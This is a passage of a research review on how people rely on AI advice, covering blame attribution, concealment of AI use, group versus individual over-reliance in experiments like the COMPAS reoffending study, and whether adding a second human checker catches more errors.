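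Participants consistently held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points. This was true even when they imagined being that person. In the fourth study, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one. This is surprising because people often try to shift blame away from themselves, and here they could have blamed the machine. The researchers argue that people see an AI as having little freedom to act differently, which leaves the human as the one who could have stepped in. Participants' ratings of the AI's autonomy fitted this explanation, while their beliefs about whether it had a mind did not explain the effect.

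When someone who already works with an AI brings in a colleague, each of them might feel less responsible than a lone user would, because the other person could also have stepped in. This is only a guess, since none of the four studies included a team of two people and an AI. The student programmers' answers also suggest the opposite, at least for a shared AI, which raised their felt responsibility from 2.80 to 6.05.

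However, the two results are about different kinds of responsibility. The loan studies measured blame for harm that had already happened, in an imagined case where participants had nothing to check. The programmers rated their duty to understand a suggestion before using it. Their low score when working alone shows that someone may not feel much need to check even when no other human is involved. Naming one person as accountable for an AI's decisions may therefore make it easy for an organisation to assign blame later without preventing any mistakes.

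### What people do when others can see their AI use

The effect of visibility is easier to judge from an experiment with a known right answer for every case. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, to sort 50 blurred photographs into categories such as bear, bicycle and boat. For each photograph, workers chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their choice. They had been told, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

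A personnel specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chances of another job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the scores were supposed to reflect only how accurate a worker was likely to be in another round of the same AI-assisted job.

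| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also rejected more of the AI's recommendations, with no better results than if they had chosen the extra rejections at random. Almog tested this by randomly undoing 14% of the private group's switches to the AI's recommendation. The AI's contribution to accuracy then fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points in the visible group.

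Almog explains this with a simple model. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in their own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. Someone who expects the evaluator to mark down AI use should switch only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*,

where *λ* is the expected penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. Between *κ* − *λ* and *κ*, the worker keeps an answer that the AI would probably have improved.

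To find out where workers got the idea of a penalty, Almog had some of them rate other workers' records. Raters earned more if their matched worker did well, so they had a reason to care only about accuracy. They still took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of AI use, while adding 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer. If workers expected that penalty from the specialist and the AI was 85% accurate, they would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of (0.85 − 0.36).

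Almog told half of the workers with visible AI use that the specialist already knew they had strong track records, but they cut back on the AI just as much as the other half. They seem to have worried mainly about appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. When workers could choose a compliment for their public review, 26% of those who expected the review to mention their AI use chose one about confidence in their judgement, compared with 12% of the private group.

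*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier online experiment in which people disregarded AI advice and did worse because of how they might look to others, even when others' opinions of them had no financial consequences.

These results are the best reason to doubt that the student pairs had become more discerning. People can use AI less when others can see them using it, without getting any better at judging its output, and at least one of the students described the same fear of looking bad. But the freelancers' evaluator saw a total at the end and never asked about a particular photograph, whereas a partner can ask why someone accepted a suggestion, and can also say that accepting it was sensible. Combining visibility with that kind of conversation might work better than visibility alone.

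### When people hide their AI use

Almog's freelancers could not conceal how often they switched, but most people at work or university can hide their AI use, and many do. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities, using other undergraduates as interviewers so that students would speak more freely. Most described hiding their AI use from classmates and teachers, for instance by closing the tab or dimming the screen. Eight were willing to talk about it in limited circumstances, such as with close friends or people who already used AI openly.

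Shame generally led the students to hide their AI use rather than reduce it or check the output more carefully. One student who closed the ChatGPT tab quickly after asking a question also admitted to judging classmates who used it. A partner is unlikely to make such students more careful, because the partner can only question an AI answer if they know it came from AI. Otherwise, they may take a chatbot's mistake for a friend's considered opinion.

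Employees have similar reasons to hide their use of AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes workers who hid signs of AI use to avoid negative judgements, although one participant happily used ChatGPT on a big screen in front of colleagues. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that freelancers may have an especially strong motive to hide it, since their next job depends on clients' reviews.

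The fear of disapproval has some basis. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment that Atlassian, a company that sells software for teams, ran with nearly 1,000 American office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Yet about three in four of the workers Atlassian surveyed said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers. The true figure could be lower, because people who hide their AI use may also be reluctant to admit it in a survey.

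Secrecy can also keep a group from learning about the AI's failures. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one lecturer would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because the colleagues were so enthusiastic about AI. Teams need stories like that to know where to check. Several people in the same study were more willing to explain how they had used AI than to put a simple label on their work, because they feared a label would make them lose credit for their own contribution. Teams might therefore learn more by asking what the AI did and what the person checked than by asking only whether someone used AI.

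Using AI may also make people less likely to involve a colleague at all. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. Their comments suggest that some felt awkward about revealing their AI use, and that others wanted to appear competent and independent. A worker who asks a colleague about a doubtful AI answer has to admit both to needing help and to having used AI.

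The stigma of using AI seems to weaken as AI becomes ordinary. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that professionals reviewing code in a setting where AI use was routine did not mark the author down for disclosing it. Gai and colleagues had earlier found such a penalty overall, but not among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves.

Less stigma should make it easier for partners to show each other their prompts and admit their doubts, but it may also remove one reason people use AI less around others. If the student programmers used less AI code mainly because they were embarrassed to be seen copying it, a partner will have less effect in an office where everyone does the same.

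## Do groups that must agree follow AI less than individuals?

People can ignore a partner who only watches or comments. But in a group that must agree on one answer, such as a hiring panel or an admissions committee, anyone who objects to the AI's advice can hold up the decision. That ought to keep the group from following some of the wrong advice.

In the larger of the two direct comparisons described here, groups adopted 68% of an AI's wrong answers, while people working alone adopted 53%. A small experiment with logic puzzles suggested instead that groups follow AI less than individuals do. Expert quiz teams rarely gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one. Groups seem to resist wrong advice best when a member can show the others why it is wrong, which is much easier with a puzzle than with a prediction about someone's future.

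### Predicting who will reoffend

For the larger comparison, Chiang and colleagues recruited 326 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, such as the defendant's age, race, past crimes and current charge. Beside the profile, participants also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to assess defendants' risk.

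Everyone first judged eight practice cases alone and learned the true outcome after each. COMPAS got five of the eight right, and participants did about as well. They then judged six more cases without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct prediction. Ninety-three people did this alone, and the other 233 worked in 92 groups, 49 of three and 43 of two. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and could not move on until they all chose the same answer.

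| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Overall reliance | 60% | 73% |
| Discrimination | 63 − 53 = 10 points | 76 − 68 = 8 points |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Groups were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

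Overall accuracy doesn't show the groups' extra over-reliance because COMPAS was right only slightly more than half the time. Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals when COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. These effects would cancel out if COMPAS were right about 54% of the time (15 ÷ (13 + 15)), which is close to its actual rate of 56.7% (17 of the 30 profiles in the pool). If COMPAS had been right 80% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have scored about 67% and individuals 60%.

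Some of the matches with COMPAS's wrong answers would have happened anyway. In a pilot study, people who judged the same profiles without AI were right 47.5% of the time and matched COMPAS's prediction 42.3% of the time. If *p* is COMPAS's accuracy and *y* is the share of its mistakes that unaided people also make, then in a yes-or-no task

agreement − accuracy = (1 − *p*) × (2*y* − 1),

which gives a *y* of about 44%. Individuals who saw the advice were therefore about nine points more likely to give COMPAS's wrong answer than people who did not, and groups were about 24 points more likely.

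No groups worked without COMPAS, so part of that 24-point increase could come from discussion rather than the advice. But when fewer than half of people make a mistake on their own, pooling their judgements would normally make the mistake rarer.

### How groups settled disagreements

The chat logs give some indication of why groups went along with COMPAS. Some groups opened with its prediction and spent the discussion deciding whether it was reasonable. Others argued from the defendant's profile and used COMPAS as support. One member described a defendant as "squeaky clean for 42 years" and added that the machine agreed.

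COMPAS also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another disagreed. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then gave way.

A firm objection could have the opposite effect. In another group, COMPAS predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and one member thought the case could go either way. Another objected that this was only a second offence and that the defendant had committed the first as a juvenile, and the rest of the group agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's advice when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member strongly disagrees. They did not report how often each pattern occurred, so this explanation is plausible but rests on examples. If they are right, a group may need someone to object. *We Ran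 a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites evidence that a language model playing devil's advocate can help.

Group members had little basis for objecting strongly to COMPAS's predictions. When Chiang and colleagues asked people which facts in a profile most affected those predictions, their answers barely correlated with the correct ones (0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members). Discussing the cases had not clearly improved group members' understanding of how the program worked.

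Some of the difference between groups and individuals may come from a reminder in the chatroom. Every group discussion opened with an automatic message that repeated COMPAS's prediction. People working alone had no chatroom, so they saw the prediction only once.

### Comparison with a majority vote

Even without any discussion, a group's rate of over-reliance can differ from that of its members. Suppose three people judge a case separately and take a majority vote. If each follows wrong advice with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority follows it with probability

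*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*) = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

For wrong advice, this formula turns the individuals' rate of 53% into 54.5%, well below the groups' actual 68%. For right advice, it turns 63% into 69%, compared with the groups' actual 76%. By this benchmark, voting without discussion would have raised discrimination from 10 points to almost 15, whereas the groups' actual figure was 8.

The benchmark is rough, partly because people may tend to follow wrong advice on the same, harder cases, which would change the result of a vote. Any mix of easy and hard cases could produce at most about 60%, which is still below 68%. Reaching 60% would require people to follow the wrong advice 75% of the time on some cases and never on the rest. However, the rates for individuals and groups each have a margin of error of about seven points, so such a mix combined with chance could explain the gap.

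The other problem is that 43 of the 92 groups had only two members, so they had no majority when they disagreed. Suppose these pairs always settled disagreements by following COMPAS, while groups of three took a majority vote. A pair would then reject wrong advice only if both members rejected it, so pairs would follow it 78% of the time (1 − 0.47²).

| | Individuals | Groups, if split pairs follow COMPAS | Actual groups |
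|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| Right advice followed | 63% | 77% | 76% |

This simple rule comes close to both of the groups' actual rates, which suggests that using the AI as a tiebreaker could account for most of the difference, even if discussion did not make anyone trust COMPAS more. The match does not prove that groups behaved this way, and members of a three-person group also had to persuade anyone who disagreed.

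### Confidence, credit and fairness

People working alone were much less confident when they went against COMPAS, but group members were not. Group members who correctly rejected its advice rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Having others agree probably makes it easier to stand by a decision to overrule the AI, which could matter to a doctor or judge who has to defend such a decision later. However, these groups overruled wrong advice less often than individuals did.

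After the last case, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame for each decision. Chiang and colleagues scored an equal share as 1. For correct decisions, individuals gave themselves 1.10 and COMPAS 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and COMPAS 0.96. For wrong decisions, working in a group made no reliable difference to how much blame people gave themselves or the AI.

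There is no sign that group members shifted blame onto the AI. An equal share of the blame is half for someone working alone with an AI and a third for someone who also has teammates. The scores are adjusted for this, so a group member with the same score as an individual still took a smaller share.

Accuracy also differed less by race for groups than for individuals. Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points lower than for White defendants. Groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of White defendants. On the other measures of fairness, groups and individuals did not differ reliably.

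### Groups whose members think differently

Members who judge cases in different ways might be less likely to accept the same mistake. To test this, Chiang and colleagues measured how much each participant's predictions, made without AI a few days earlier, depended on the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They called a group diverse only if every pair of members differed sharply on this measure.

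The 13 diverse groups matched COMPAS in 60% of cases, and the other 79 groups in 75%. But the diverse groups were no more accurate, so their lower reliance may have been general distrust rather than better judgement. In one test with two profiles that were identical except for race, diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two about the same.

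Group size may explain part of this. A group of two has one pair of members to compare, while a group of three has three pairs, so groups of two could qualify as diverse more easily. Chiang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the result because there were so few diverse groups.

### How far the result applies

People were not assigned entirely at random to work alone or in a group. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 had been due to join a group but were switched after waiting more than five minutes for teammates. The experimenters also removed group members who did nothing for two minutes, which may have left the groups with more attentive people. On the practice cases, individuals and group members had done equally well and relied on COMPAS to the same extent, so these changes probably don't explain the whole difference.

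The participants were anonymous strangers with no legal training, working on a task at which unaided people did no better than chance. They might have had more reason to overrule the AI if they had known the subject, and people who knew each other might have been more willing to argue. The experiment also tested only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from the AI. Studies of flight crews and paired monitors address whether working together helps people notice something the AI has missed.

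### Logic puzzles

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups over-relied on AI less than individuals did. They gave 19 logic puzzles to Master's students, 22 of whom worked alone while the rest worked in groups of four. The students consulted an apparent chatbot whose answers the researchers had written in advance. Thirteen answers were correct and six were wrong, with the first nine all correct to build trust.

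Everyone spent a minute alone on each puzzle and recorded an answer. Students working individually then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to decide. Some groups also saw it then and discussed it for two minutes. Other groups talked for a minute and agreed on an answer before they saw the chatbot's.

Groups were reliably less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Groups and individuals were about equally likely to stick with a wrong answer when the chatbot was right, so groups did not seem to be rejecting its advice indiscriminately. Individuals finished with 69% of puzzles right, about the same as the chatbot's 68%. Groups that saw the chatbot's answer first scored 79%, and groups that talked first scored 75%.

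In the groups that talked first, the chatbot helped more than discussion did. Discussion cut their total errors from 38 to 32, and seeing the chatbot's answers then cut them to 19. Natali and colleagues nevertheless conclude that discussion with peers is the most powerful way to improve performance. The groups had only a minute to talk, so a longer discussion might have achieved more.

The experiment was very small. Natali and colleagues report six groups, although their statistics imply seven. The starting points also differed. Individuals started with their own answer, while groups started with either an average of their members' answers, weighted by confidence, or an answer they had already agreed on. A right answer is harder to change when several people support it, which may explain some of the groups' advantage.

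### Expert quiz teams

Gor and colleagues ran quiz tournaments with much more knowledgeable groups. Nine teams, drawn from 23 experienced players, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On the questions that tested reliance, each team agreed on its own answer before seeing its two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores.

Teams started with the right answer 43% of the time and finished with it 82% of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59%. Someone who always knew which AI to trust would have scored 78%, so the players were doing more than choosing between the AI answers.

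In the 666 cases where a team started with the right answer, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable to the 68% in the reoffending experiment, because the 68% includes groups that would have made the same mistake without AI. At least one of the AIs also agreed with the quiz team in 604 of the 666 cases, so the teams had little reason to switch.

Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their detailed breakdown shows no such errors in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed with each other. It does show a rate of 12.9% in the 62 cases where, apparently, neither AI supported the team's right answer.

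That 12.9% is the fairest figure to compare with other experiments. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people working alone gave up a right answer at most 20% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. The quiz teams did slightly better, but their figure comes from only eight errors in 62 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 23%. No one played alone in the tournaments, so it is unclear whether the players resisted bad advice because they were in teams or because they were good at quizzes.

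The teams were much more likely to miss a right AI answer when another AI repeated their mistake. In the 31 cases where one AI gave the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to correct themselves 64.5% of the time. When neither AI repeated their mistake, they missed a right AI answer only 2% of the time. Like the people who cited COMPAS to support their case, the players seem to have treated an AI's agreement as confirmation that they were right.

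### Why the results differ

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues | Gor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | predicting reoffending | logic puzzles | quiz questions |
| People | online workers | Master's students | experienced quiz players |
| Group size | 2 or 3 | 4 | up to 3 |
| Answer recorded before seeing the AI's | no | yes | yes |
| Number of AIs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Over-reliance compared with individuals | higher | lower | not tested |

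The type of question is probably the most important difference. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen, but one AI made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. A player who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can show the others that the answer must be element 7, nitrogen, so one knowledgeable member is enough to correct the whole group. By contrast, nobody can show in advance that a defendant will stay out of trouble, so a member who is right may be no more persuasive than one who is wrong.

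Expertise probably helped the quiz players, but other evidence suggests that expertise has a limited effect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave its verdict without an explanation, tutors also erred on 66.0% of the cases the AI got wrong, and the public on 75.5%. When people saw only the AI's reasoning, the two groups did not reliably differ. In the quiz tournaments, teams of middling skill best balanced accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, while some strong teams rejected too much good advice.

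Committing to an answer first may also have made the quiz teams harder to mislead. In the puzzle experiment, groups that agreed on an answer before seeing the chatbot's were less likely to follow its mistakes than groups that saw its answer first, but more likely to stick with their own mistakes. Answering first cannot explain why groups in that experiment did better than individuals, because the individuals had also answered first.

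The quiz players had plenty of chances to learn which AIs to trust. In another part of the game, where AIs could answer without permission, one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to silence it for the rest of the game. When their two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. People in the reoffending experiment had only eight practice cases to learn from.

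Having two AIs may also have helped the quiz teams. When the AIs disagreed, a team could see that at least one of them was wrong, whereas a group with only COMPAS had no second AI to compare it with. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs. Strong agreement within a panel increased over-reliance, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

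Stakes seem less important, because the puzzle groups had no tournament to win and still over-relied less than individuals. The quiz players were competing in front of their peers, which may have motivated them more than the prizes of up to $150. None of these experiments changed one factor at a time, so the factors' relative importance is a matter of judgement.

### Talking to colleagues or asking ChatGPT

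A well-publicised study of executives compared talking to peers with consulting ChatGPT, so it does not test whether groups follow AI less than individuals do. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, a maker of AI chips. Participants saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast, then either talked to their peers or consulted ChatGPT (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

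Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied too heavily on past trends and that executives gave its answers too much authority.

The executives who talked to peers did not use AI, so the study compares advice from peers with advice from ChatGPT. It does not show whether groups rely on ChatGPT less than individuals do, because no executives consulted it together. Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend combining AI with discussion, but they did not test that combination.

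Everyone in the study also forecast the same share price, so an unexpected rise could have made the optimists more accurate than the cautious groups. Showing that talking to peers improves judgement in general would require repeating the exercise with many companies, including some whose shares did better than expected.

### How much AI text do teams keep?

Field experiments have more realistic tasks but rarely measure how often people accept wrong answers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes one in which 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing solutions to real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development.

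For those who used AI, the researchers measured how many sentences in the final proposal closely matched the AI's. Many participants kept AI text for more than three-quarters of their proposal, whether they worked alone or with a colleague, while some kept none. The researchers did not report testing whether pairs kept less than individuals.

The student programmers, by contrast, took almost no code from the AI when they had a partner. The tools may explain the difference, since the students' assistant mostly gave hints, whereas the professionals could ask for finished paragraphs.

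Keeping AI text isn't necessarily over-reliance, since the proposals written with AI were better on average. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that about 15% of pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth, compared with 8% of individuals with AI and 6% of individuals without it. The difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI could be due to chance.

In the same experiment, participants came up with five ideas and chose one to develop, which is a more direct test of judgement. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while both individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Pairs therefore seem to have lost their advantage in choosing when they had AI, although the ideas they chose were still better because AI had improved the whole set.

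The researchers suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, whereas a colleague is more likely to object. They also suggest that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully develop themselves. Either effect could weaken a pair's judgement even when both members take the work seriously. The experiment did not test whether pairs were better at spotting false statements, which is a different skill from choosing the best of several promising ideas.

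## Does a second checker catch more AI errors?

The groups in the reoffending and puzzle experiments talked until they agreed on an answer. Many workplaces instead have two people check the same work separately, and either can report an error. In hospitals, two nurses may each calculate the same drug dose. A law firm could have two people check the citations in an AI-written brief in the same way.

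In experiments where two people searched images separately, the pair found far more than one person did. But people who monitored an automated system while busy with other tasks checked it less when they had a partner, and in several experiments pairs did no better than one person. Most of this evidence comes from simulated machinery or from checks on human work, so it applies to today's AI only by analogy.

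### What two independent checkers would catch

Suppose one checker catches 70% of errors and misses 30%. If a second checker is equally good and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the pair catches 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this example and adds that a third checker would bring the total to 97.3%. If each of *n* checkers independently catches a share *r* of the errors, then

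share caught = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If having a partner makes people careless, the share of errors each person catches can fall from 70% to about 45% before the pair does no better than one person working alone. Two people who each miss 55% of errors will both miss the same error about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), assuming their misses are independent. In general, the break-even rate is 1 − √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of errors a person catches when working alone.

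| One person alone catches | Two independent checkers catch | Break-even rate for each partner | Drop from the solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 16% | 46% |
| 44% | 69% | 25% | 43% |
| 70% | 91% | 45% | 35% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 78% | 18% |

Excellent checkers have the least room for carelessness, since one of them alone would catch nearly everything. People who check AI output seem to catch far fewer errors, which puts them closer to the top of the table. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44%. At those rates, even two people working independently would miss many errors.

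A second checker also raises more false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the AI's correct outputs, so two of them working independently would object to 19%. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the second expert would catch about 12 more errors and raise about 86 more false alarms. A second expert is worth adding if a missed error could kill a patient and a false alarm takes a minute to resolve, but not for routine emails.

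Adding still more people can reduce the share of errors caught. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. Sagan assumed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, if each person catches 70% of errors alone and loses 15% of that rate for each colleague, a crew of two catches 84%, three catch 87%, five catch 81% and six catch 68%.

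### Errors that both people miss

Even careful partners will catch fewer than 91% of errors if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a fifth of the AI's errors are ones that nobody on the staff knows enough to spot. Someone who catches 70% of all errors is then catching 87.5% of those that can be spotted. A second checker can help only with those, so the pair catches 79% of the total (0.8 × (1 − 0.125²)). The break-even rate also rises, from 45% to about 52%.

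Something similar happens whenever some errors are harder to spot than others. If two equally good checkers have an average chance *m* of missing an error, then

share missed by both = *m*² + variance of the miss rate across errors.

The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to catch, so differences in difficulty always reduce the gain from a second person. In the example, the variance is about 0.12, which raises the share of errors that both people miss from 9% to 21%.

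AI checkers also miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. In the study of AI-drafted messages, by contrast, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A person and an AI might therefore complement each other better than two AIs would, though the two studies' tasks were too different to be sure.

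Some human misses are close to random, so a second look can often catch them. Wolfe et al. (2024) asked people to search for a letter T among Ls and showed them the same displays twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing a T both times should equal the product of the miss rates for the two showings. The results mostly fitted this pattern.

Errors in AI work may be harder to spot than a misplaced letter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble the human errors reviewers have learned to look for. It adds that developers train AI on human approval, which favours output that looks right to people. Both checkers could then find the same mistake convincing. The paper makes an argument about AI-generated research and does not measure the effect, but it gives a reason not to assume that two reviewers will make independent mistakes.

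### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

Skitka tested the effect of adding a second crew member in the flight simulator used earlier to show how an automated aid leads people to miss events. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Each pair had a pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons, and a co-pilot. Both were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilot also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

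On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no reliable difference to either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal version of the experiment, concludes that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

If a lone student missed 1.85 events, a pair checking independently would have missed only about 0.6. Errors on wrong instructions would have dropped from 3.25 to about 1.8. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment had a good chance of detecting gains that large, but it could have failed to detect a gain of half an error.

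The researchers did not record how often anyone looked at the gauges, so they could not tell why adding a second person did not help. The co-pilots may have relied on the pilots to watch the gauges, or they may have been too busy with the arithmetic. Even a co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button. A partner with no other task might have caught more errors, but few workplaces can spare someone just to check.

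Training helped more than a partner did. The experimenters told some students they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments and others that they had to. A third set had to check every instruction and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students had to check | 3.31 |
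| Students learned about both kinds of error and had to check | 2.59 |

Only training that described the mistake reliably helped, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Ordering people to check had no clear effect. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" on screen with every instruction, and this made no difference either. People may get used to a constant reminder, whereas describing the mistake shows them what could go wrong.

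Even the best training did not reduce omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people an obvious moment to check, but without an alert they have to keep watching for problems themselves. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. In a companion simulation at NASA, professional pilots in two-person crews also showed automation bias, but the study had no comparable group of lone pilots.

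### Pairs monitoring a simulated chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin ran a series of experiments that measured effort directly. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people, nearly all students, worked in a simulated control room for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and opened and closed valves to replace coolant. They also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers and proposed what to do.

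Participants could check each of the system's 144 diagnoses by clicking on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. They had five seconds to start checking. Some participants were solely responsible for this task. The others believed that they shared it with the person at the next workstation, and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk.

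| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Each person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Two partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |

People with a partner did about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. A pair's combined total was slightly higher than one person's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This difference also shrank during the session, because people working alone began to check slightly more and people with partners slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so asking people how hard they are trying may not reveal social loafing.

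The main problem seems to have been reduced effort rather than partners checking the same cases. Two people who each check 59% of cases independently would together check 83%, close to the 87% that the pairs achieved. If both had checked as often as people working alone, they would have covered about 95%. Pairs still checked more cases than people working alone (87% versus 78%), so the experiment is compatible with either a modest benefit from a second person or none.

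The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured how much people checked but not how many errors they caught. Cymek measured both in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People with a partner found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person alone. If partners miss failures independently of each other, a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person only when someone working alone catches at least about 89% of failures. Either the people working alone were very good at catching failures, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

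Participants who expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs of them found more failures than one person did. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had reported a similar result from an experiment with 46 people. Those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure, but expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

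### One check after another

In many offices, the second checker starts after the first has finished and can see what the first found, unless the employer hides it. Cymek summarises several experiments on how this affects people.

Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people check a document that someone else had already reviewed. The second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but did not reduce their effort when the first reviewer was less reliable.

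Another experiment, published in 2016, used ultrasound images of a copper part. Some second inspectors heard that a highly experienced colleague had checked the images first, but the colleague's marks showed only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors found as many flaws as others who had heard nothing about the colleague's experience. The marks they saw apparently influenced them more than the colleague's reputation did.

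Cymek and Manzey (2022) ran two experiments in which people did quality control in a simulated chemical plant while handling two other tasks. Partners who could not see each other's results worked as hard as people working alone. Second checkers who could see a very reliable partner's results checked much less and missed more defects, and they did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

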